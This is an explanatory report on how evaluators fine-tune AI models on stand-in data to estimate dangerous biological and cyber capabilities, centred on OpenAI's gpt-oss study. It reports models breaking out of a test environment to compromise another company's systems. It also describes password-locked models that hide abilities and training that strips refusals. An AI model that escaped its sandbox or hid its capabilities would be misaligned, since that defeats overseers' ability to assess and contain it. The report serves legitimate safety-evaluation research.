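# Proxy Data and Hazardous Data in Fine-Tuning Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

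## Why evaluators train on stand-in data

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or by making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testers run them too. Most of these evaluations test the model as it is. But someone who obtains the model may train it further, so a low score on the released version is poor evidence of what the further-trained model could do. Some evaluators therefore train the model further themselves and test the result.

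The data that would best teach a model to do harm, such as unpublished software flaws or detailed weapons research, is mostly secret, legally controlled or unsafe to keep. Training data like this, which comes from the hazardous field itself and which an attacker might use, is called target data. Evaluators usually train on proxy data instead, which is harmless, sanitized or from a neighbouring field, such as ordinary laboratory questions or security puzzles. They then have to judge from the result what the model could do if someone else trained it on data the evaluators have never seen.

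### How people train and retrain a model

In pretraining, developers feed a language model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples from one domain, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve its performance there. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The data for supervised fine-tuning is therefore a set of worked examples, while the data for reinforcement learning is a set of tasks with a reliable way to score the attempts.

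Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training sets) for download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take back parameters it has already published. The company also can't see what people do with the model, and anyone who makes a malicious version can pass it to many others. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to fine-tune that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Closed models carry some risk too, since some companies let customers fine-tune them through an online service.

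### The inability claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. For an AI model, the simplest version rests on an inability claim, where the developer argues that the model is acceptably safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted such a case for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Under their definition, the system must be incapable "even absent any safeguards", so a model that could do harm but usually declines to help does not qualify.

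Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer has to show:

- A red team (testers who play the attacker) has listed the ways in which someone could use the unrestricted model to cause an unacceptable outcome.
- The red team has designed safe tasks such that a model which fails them could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
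- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.
- The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

Clymer and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can miss an ability when the training data is too scarce or too uniform, or when the model could do the task in a way the examples do not show. They also note that people can train an open model on data that gives it new abilities. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might own a private, purpose-built database of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator has, and that better examples can produce better performance. An evaluator's failure to raise a model's score is then weaker evidence that no one else could raise it.

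*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) expected early safety cases to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and later ones to drop that argument as models cross the dangerous thresholds. This seems to have happened for the strongest models in cybersecurity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The developer of a closed model can then base its safety case on controls such as monitoring and restricted access. A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of those controls, so its safety case has to rely more on showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

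### Why evaluators avoid target data

Evaluators train on stand-in data because the attacker's own material, though it would remove much of the guesswork, is hard to obtain and risky to use. Laws restrict who may hold or share some of it, and governments keep other parts secret; Goemans and colleagues mention attack methods that never become public for reasons of national security. Training on it also produces a dangerous model, which the evaluator must then guard, since nobody can recall a leaked copy. The data is also expensive because specialists have to write or check the examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which reports OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) judged that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Some of the knowledge is scarce in any form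 because practitioners never wrote it down.

### Three ways in which fine-tuning raises a score

The simplest way fine-tuning can raise a model's test score is by stopping it from refusing. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and most tests give no marks for a refusal, so a model can score near zero on questions it is able to answer. Fine-tuning easily removes this training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, collects findings that a few hostile examples weaken refusals and that entirely harmless data can too. One team undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Proxy data should therefore work very well for removing refusals, since the subject of the training data hardly matters.

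Fine-tuning can also bring out latent capabilities, which are abilities or knowledge that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Evaluators call this process elicitation. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly found such capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Its explanation is that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and the examples only taught it to write the reasoning out.

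*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains simply why so little data is enough. Suppose the model stores $m$ possible ways of responding to a task, and nothing yet indicates which one the user wants. A single example that fits only one of them removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the answer in the example is just yes or no. The example identifies a skill the model already has. If so, a harmless example might identify a hazardous skill about as well as a hazardous example would, provided that both use the same stored ability. Whether they do needs to be tested case by case.

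Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning teaches models much that is new. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises a widespread view that supervised fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, and that forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes the model invent more falsehoods. But fine-tuning can sometimes add an ability. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found gains beyond the pretrained state in six image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The gains were largest on ImageNet itself and on altered versions with the same categories, and smaller on datasets with other categories. This pattern is worrying for anyone relying on proxy data, because an ability learned from that data may carry over less well to the hazardous material it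 stands in for.

Two toy models from Donoway and colleagues make the problem more exact. In one, the questions on a test fall into separate kinds, each with its own rule, and learning a rule cuts the model's error on that kind by an amount $\Delta$. Training that covers a share $\pi$ of the questions then cuts the average error by only $\pi\Delta$. Read the covered share as what proxy data has in common with the target field, and proxy training gives a fraction $\pi$ of the benefit of full target training. In the other, a model must meet every one of $n$ separate concepts before it can do the task at all. With random examples that takes about $n$ times the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ draws, which for 100 concepts comes to roughly 520. Proxy data that lacks ten of the hundred will never complete the set, however long the training goes on. (Real networks are messier than this, as Donoway and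 colleagues say themselves.)

An evaluator would like to know in advance whether a given model needs teaching or only a pointer. The starting score does not settle it, since a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that they compute from the training run, the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \,\right]$$

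Here $\ell_i$ is the model's prediction error on training example $i$ when that example is first used, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum estimates how much generally useful information the model has learned from the data. When the ability was latent, the total is small and each further example adds less. When the model has to learn the ability from scratch, the amount per example can rise for a while before it falls. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure experimentally, found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

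In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe, a model first learned a related skill (multiplication in a different notation), and the information it then needed for the main task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Related data can evidently teach part of the target task, which is encouraging for an evaluator who has only proxy data. But an attacker could prepare a model in the same way and then need far less target data, so the scarcity of that data offers less protection. These results come from arithmetic and general reasoning tasks in fairly small models, and the measured amount of information changes with the training method.

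### Proxy data and proxy tests

A proxy test is a harmless test whose score stands in for a dangerous ability. Evaluators need such tests for much the same reasons they need proxy data. As Clymer and colleagues remark, it would be dangerous to check directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon. Proxy data and proxy tests are easy to confuse because the same set of laboratory questions can serve as either. An evaluator trains a model on proxy data and uses a proxy test to score it afterwards.

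A proxy test can mislead even without fine-tuning. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task. Using written protocols as the only proxy for laboratory performance would have overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped.

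Now add fine-tuning. Let $T$ be the score on a proxy test and $D$ the dangerous ability itself, on the same scale (a convenient fiction), and let the subscripts show which data went into the training. The evaluator observes $T_{\text{proxy}}$ and wants to know $D_{\text{target}}$. The difference between them splits in two:

$$D_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{proxy}} = \left(D_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{target}}\right) + \left(T_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

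The bracket that contains $D$ is the error from the test, and the bracket with $T$ in both places is the error from the training data. The two errors may have the same sign, in which case the evaluator's estimate is badly wrong. They may also partly cancel, if an easy test raises the model's score while weak training data lowers it, but an evaluator who can measure neither error has no grounds for assuming this.

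*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, includes a made-up example answer in which a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence against expert-level ability. If a model scored 55% after training on proxy data but would have scored 65% after training on target data, the developer would wrongly report that the test had ruled out that ability. This error would come entirely from the training data, even if the test and threshold were sound.

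### The gain ratio

A single number can express how well proxy data did. The gain ratio (a shorthand adopted here, with no standing in the literature) is the improvement on the target test from proxy data, divided by the improvement from target data:

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{proxy}} - S_0}{S_{\text{target}} - S_0}$$

$S_0$ is the model's score before fine-tuning, and the other two are its scores after training on each kind of data. All three come from the same test in the hazardous field. A value of 1 means the harmless training raised the score as much as the hazardous training did, and 0 means it did not change the score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a fraction of the same form to measure how much of the gap fine-tuning recovers when it can adjust only a limited number of parameters.

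Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions on such a test. Proxy data lifts it to 52 and target data to 60, so the gain ratio is 22/30, or about 0.73. Suppose also (all of these scores are invented) that one could trace each gain to its cause:

| Cause of the gain | Points from proxy data | Points from target data | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals stop | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Latent capability comes out | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
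| The model learns something new | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| All together | 22 | 30 | 0.73 |

The overall ratio of 0.73 is fairly high mostly because of effects that almost any training data would produce. Suppose an evaluator applies this ratio to a second model that never refused and had no latent ability to bring out. Proxy training raises its score by 4 points. Dividing by 0.73 predicts that target data would add about 5.5 points, but the true figure in this example is 12. It therefore makes sense to remove refusals before measuring the starting score, and to be suspicious of a high ratio from a study that did not.

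The ratio also depends on the model, the test and the amount of training. Models differ in what they already store. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical terms and their code numbers, found that latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a fact, and that the same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another. If the test requires an unusual answer format, both kinds of data may raise scores quickly just by teaching the format. If the test is too easy, both may reach the top score, giving a ratio near 1 regardless of how well the proxy data substitutes for the hazardous data. Proxy data may also keep pace for the first few hundred examples and fall behind once the shared material runs out, so a ratio from a short run can overstate its value as a substitute.

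The gain ratio is undefined when training on target data gives no gain, because the denominator is then zero. When the gain is only a point or two, chance variation in the scores can push the ratio below zero or well above one. Calculating the denominator also requires training on target data, so a measured gain ratio has to come from someone who had the hazardous material, or from an experiment in which a harmless field stands in for the hazardous one.

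## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested it. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments, call this method malicious fine-tuning. They note that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, a measure that covers only the version the developer publishes.

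The team had OpenAI's own training methods and advice from outside experts, but it still trained mostly on harmless data or data from neighbouring subjects. The study is therefore a fair example of a proxy-data test by a well-equipped developer.

### The attacker and the refusals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a threshold called High for each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their fine-tuning tests because they thought gpt-oss was far from that threshold and doubted that a little more training would bring it much closer.

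OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect data in the hazardous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train a finished one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which few real attackers could match. The imagined attacker can also collect data that teaches harm directly, but the team mostly used substitutes for such data.

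The team first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. The team also tested a version with only this added training, which provides a baseline free of refusals for measuring any further gain.

### The biology training data

For the biology run, Wallace and colleagues combined the anti-refusal training with several sorts of subject data and trained the model to use a web browser as it worked. The data falls into five kinds:

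| Kind of data | What the model practised | Closeness to target data |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | Biology and chemistry questions, laboratory planning | Mostly ordinary science, plus some questions written as proxies for hazardous knowledge |
| Internal sets | Organic chemistry, a biology translation task, practical know-how | Ordinary science, except perhaps the know-how |
| Synthetic protocol errors | Finding mistakes that another model had put into laboratory protocols | Ordinary laboratory work |
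| Browsing tasks | Searching the web for answers | General skill |
| Anti-refusal data | Complying with unsafe requests | Unsafe in subject, but aimed at compliance |

Nearly all the kinds of data in these sets were proxy data, but the study does not give the sets' sizes, so the exact share is unknown. The most likely exception is the set on practical know-how, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Wallace and colleagues say that they curated tasks "related to threat creation", and OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with the models, mentions expert data relevant to biological risk. Neither description suggests that the team used secret weapons research.

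Gryphon also helped write two of the four main biology tests, so some of the training may have resembled the tests in style as well as subject. That resemblance could raise a score without making the model much more useful to an attacker. The study has no experiment that would separate this effect from a real gain in capability.

### Biology scores rose, mostly for general reasons

The study used proxy data for training, and most of its tests were proxies too. Wallace and colleagues call these tests benign proxies, which measure how well a model handles key steps where people tend to get stuck. Of the four main tests, only a set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat drew many refusals from the released model.

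| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% for the higher of two baselines; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
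| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

A "strong" expert here is one who scored at the 80th percentile of those who took the test. Tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Each scientist then described a mistake in one step and the failed result, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong.

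The largest visible jump came on the long-form questions, where the fine-tuned model beat the experts. The released model scored zero because it always refused, so the jump may reflect very little new knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise in the biology scores partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability in biology. They add, in discussing the cyber results, that most of the biology improvement came from the anti-refusal training and the browser.

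As with refusals, the subject of the training data matters little for browsing, because a model that has learned to search can look up facts in any field where the web has answers. So harmless data probably captured most of the gain available from removing refusals and teaching the model to browse. But this is little evidence of whether harmless data could also replace hazardous data in teaching the model something it did not know and could not look up.

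Protocol debugging comes closer to testing that. The team found early on that the model lagged furthest behind experts in this skill, and made the synthetic errors to improve it. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA. The published results don't show whether gpt-oss could not learn the skill from any dataset of this size or whether invented errors are a poor substitute for the mistakes people make in the lab.

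The study mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, an earlier closed model that the company had already judged to be below High in biology. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test and did worse on the other three. (OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final release version rather than the near-final one used in the study, shows o3 ahead on the tacit-knowledge test too.) SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, ran four further tests. On average across these, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

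Wallace and colleagues compared a specially trained gpt-oss with the released versions of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not fine-tune. They point out that this understates what the other models could do. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that the release would add little to what open models already offered. The bias does not help determine how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

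### Training on security puzzles added almost nothing

For the cyber run, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Some came from high-school and university competitions, and others had no difficulty label. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for testing. It also tested the model in four easy cyber ranges and one of medium difficulty. Cyber ranges are small simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

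The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, though OpenAI puts the fine-tuned version only three percentage points behind. Every model scored zero in the cyber ranges without hints. The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored zero unless they had hints, whereas the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them.

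The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, and a method in which the model proposes several next steps and picks the best. No such method added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help eventually. To estimate how many an attacker would need, they fitted this curve to the professional-level results:

$$\text{success within } k \text{ attempts} = 100 \cdot \left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

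Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for the tendency of a model that fails once to fail again in the same way. If attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1, and a smaller value means that each retry adds less. The curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, but it suggests that retries could help someone privately searching published code for flaws, who can fail hundreds of times, more than someone attacking a live system, who is likely to set off an alarm.

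Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why the cyber training did so little. First, the model never refused on their cyber tests, so the anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. Second, the browser hardly helped, because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Third, most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Since gpt-oss had already trained extensively on general tasks of this kind, the team was not surprised that a few hundred security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

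Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used gpt-oss-120b for comparison, raises some doubt about the first reason. On a different set of 40 security challenges, Meta saw several possible "soft refusals" from gpt-oss, in which the model described a strategy in general terms but never carried it out. A count of plain refusals could miss these. But soft refusals probably didn't hold the model back much in OpenAI's tests, because anti-refusal training barely changed the scores there.

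The third reason matters most for proxy data. If a model fails because it loses track of time or gives up, real attack data might not have helped much more than puzzles did. That would be reassuring about gpt-oss, but not about a later model that manages long tasks well, because such a model might lack the specialist knowledge missing from the puzzles.

### Missing vulnerabilities and filtered documents

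Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The sets included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. The cyber run therefore cannot show how much a model would gain if an attacker trained it on a private collection of zero-days, the case that Goemans and colleagues raised.

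Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, and that restoring the filtered documents through additional pretraining could give further gains. The team did not try this, although those documents were probably the closest thing to target data that OpenAI had.

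Another result in the same study seems to conflict with this one. OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size before pretraining gpt-oss. It had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, which performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it did not. Wallace and colleagues conclude that cutting the data brought no easy safety benefit, and that attackers might not gain quickly from putting biology data back.

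This is weaker evidence than it looks, because halving a collection is very different from removing a topic. Suppose that a fact appears in $k$ documents and that someone discards half of all documents at random. The chance that the fact disappears altogether is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If half the biology documents are removed at random, a fact that appears in ten of them has about a one in a thousand chance of being lost, so the model can still learn nearly all common biology from the rest. The chance rises to one in two for a fact that appears in only one document. It is unclear from the study whether OpenAI chose documents at random, so these odds are only illustrative. A working filter, by contrast, removes every copy of a hazardous fact. Scores on broad biology tests could therefore stay level after half the biology documents were removed, even if the filtered documents held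 knowledge that gpt-oss now lacks.

The comparison also includes only two models, which differ in more than their biology data. Some other advantage of gpt-oss could have masked a slight loss from the halving. A cleaner experiment would compare two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the material. This is expensive for a language model of this size, but researchers can do it with smaller ones. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that filtering worked in protein models but that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

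### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its plans: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR, which published its own account, saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days with data it could obtain, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the model was wise.

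Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's score on it could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classed the model as High. METR urged OpenAI to train on data more like that test, and OpenAI added the synthetic protocol errors in response. METR also asked for further checks on the test itself. An earlier version had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

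The reviewers moved the training data closer to the test, which is the right change for finding out how high the score can go, but it does not bring the data closer to what an attacker would use. A model that learns to spot planted errors in ordinary protocols may do well on ProtocolQA and still be of little help when a real experiment fails for a reason nobody planned. A model could also do poorly on ProtocolQA and still help with hazardous work, if that work depends on skills ProtocolQA does not test.

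OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight as implemented and one, a request for clear criteria for classing a model as High, as partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of certain expert baselines, but they cannot check how far it was from OpenAI's thresholds.

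METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study. METR also describes a case outside the scope of its review, in which a biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the result. An attacker could then start from that model and benefit from data and computing that the study's threat model does not include.

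The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It turned down a proposal to measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its benign tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is probably correct, but willingness to answer is one of the main things an attacker gains from an open model, and most of OpenAI's biology tests were too harmless to measure it.

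### No comparison with target data

The study reports a starting score $S_0$ and a proxy-trained score $S_{\text{proxy}}$ for many of its tests, but it has no run on target data and so no target-trained score $S_{\text{target}}$. The gain ratio therefore cannot be calculated for either field. In the cyber tests, for example, an evaluator with only the puzzle-trained score cannot tell how well puzzles substitute for real attack data. Suppose that puzzles raised the score by two points (an invented figure). If real attack data would also have added two points, the puzzles were a perfect substitute, but if it would have added twenty, they captured a tenth of the available gain.

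Wallace and colleagues did not publish how much each biology dataset contributed. A run without the Gryphon know-how set, for instance, would have given a rough idea of whether data closer to the hazardous field improves performance more than general science data does. The anti-refusal version isolates the effect of refusals, but the final score combines the effects of the browser, the laboratory questions and the synthetic errors.

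The study's title describes it as an estimate of the worst case, but its scores can only set a lower limit, because an attacker can use everything the team used and add more. OpenAI acknowledges this for the cyber scores, which better tools around the model could raise substantially. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum performance partly because they gave it simple tools. Missing target data also lowers the scores.

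The study's claim that gpt-oss adds little to existing open models holds up fairly well, since an attacker with hazardous data could have trained DeepSeek or Kimi on it too. That claim would fail only if gpt-oss learned much more from the data than they did. The claim that gpt-oss cannot reach High is less certain, because it depends on how much further an attacker could raise the scores, and the team never measured that with the data an attacker would most want.

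The comparison with o3 has a similar weakness. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 in 2025 after one round of proxy training, but it might not stay below o3 if someone else trains it.

### How later open-weight releases used the method

OpenAI soon applied the results to other models. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI added no biology or cyber data when training them, and concluded that the worst-case estimate for gpt-oss still applied. This is reasonable if the extra training did not improve general skills that matter in those fields. Any error in the original estimate also carries over, including any capability the tests missed for lack of target data.

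Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker, which is more convincing for an open-weight model because one expert can remove the refusals for everyone else. Meta acknowledged that a fuller evaluation of hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning, and planned to add it to later reports. In the published comparison, which used the models as released, Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 security challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11.

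Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, followed part of OpenAI's approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing and describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate latent chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. The company reports no added training in those subjects. It concluded that Inkling offered no material help beyond that of existing open models.

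Thinking Machines Lab in effect repeated the anti-refusal stage of OpenAI's method and left out the biology and cyber runs. Omitting those runs may lose less information than one would expect, because much of the biology gain in OpenAI's study came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. But anti-refusal training alone can only reveal Inkling's existing knowledge, and gives no estimate of what the model could learn from further data, even harmless data.

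All three companies relied on comparisons with models that were already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases can cross a dangerous threshold even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so they recommend judging absolute risk as well. Absolute risk is harder to judge than relative risk when testing with proxy data, because a developer cannot argue that the same missing data would have helped the rival models too. Tse and colleagues now consider worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release, and want it to cover other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another.

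The cyber results in particular are already dated. In 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete an easy cyber range without hints. Thinking Machines Lab reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Open models have improved as well. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it reported a score of 65.4% on its own held-out software tasks, against 55.3% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. These programming tasks do not measure hacking directly, but they require persistence and skill with tools. Wallace and colleagues blamed gpt-oss's lack of these abilities for most of the failures in their cyber tests. For a model that has them, training on security puzzles might add more than it did in 2025, and so might training on real vulnerabilities.

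## Models that hide or have been made to forget what they know

OpenAI's team could not tell how much of gpt-oss's ability its training had missed, because nobody knew the highest score the model could reach. Researchers avoid this problem when they take a model with a known ability, hide that ability, and measure how much of it fine-tuning restores. Proxy data is also most likely to work in these experiments, because the model already has the knowledge and the training only has to bring it out.

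### Locking a model with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities behind a password because researchers knew of only a few natural cases of models hiding abilities. For each task, they gathered good answers, mostly from a strong model, and poor answers from a much weaker one. They then trained a model to give the good answers when the prompt contained the password, a particular sentence, and the poor answers otherwise. Many of the training prompts contained wrong passwords, so that the model would learn to give good answers only for the right one. Without the password, the model performs about as badly as the weak one.

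To test fine-tuning, the team trained the locked model on demonstrations (worked examples of the task) without using the password. They compared the resulting score with the score that the password unlocks. The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Write programs that solve set problems | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
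| Mathematics | Solve problems with written reasoning | Often one, for most of the hidden performance |
| Code critiques | Explain the mistake in a faulty program | A few, but the score stays below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer questions in many academic subjects | A few hundred |
| Function composition (a toy task) | Apply a chain of simple functions to four numbers | Few, but two to four times as many if the model learned the lock from the start |

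For the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more because a one-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. Many evaluators test hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so they may need far more examples than evaluators who use tasks with long answers.

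The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. When the team trained the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, even with more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises if evaluators without weapons expertise write the demonstrations, or if the model is better at the task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

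Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, restored most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as long as the locked model sometimes produced a good answer by luck. In mathematics, the locked model that imitated the weakest model almost never produced a good answer, so training had little to reward.

The most useful experiment for judging proxy data used demonstrations of only one kind of problem. Training on a single category of mathematics fully restored performance in the other categories. Training on one group of academic subjects restored most of the others, though less evenly. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both programming and mathematics in one model, demonstrations from either subject restored both, even when each had its own password. They suggest this may be because giving correct answers in general comes more easily to the model than giving correct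 answers about biology in particular.

In all these cases the lock covered the training problems as well as the test problems. The team also tried training on a subject they had left out of the locking data, but this didn't make unlocking easier, because the model had learned to underperform in that subject too.

Training on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score on two of the four main tasks, which shows that further training can partly undo a lock even when the examples are poor. Good demonstrations raised the score much more.

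### Training on some facts and testing on others

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as facts useful for making weapons. An evaluator can test whether it worked by retraining the model on those facts, but a high score afterwards doesn't settle the question, because the facts may have been in the model all along or the retraining may have taught them again.

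Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solve this by retraining on different facts from the ones they test. They take a collection of independent facts, where knowing all but one does not help anyone guess the last. They apply unlearning to the whole collection and split it at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. Then they retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

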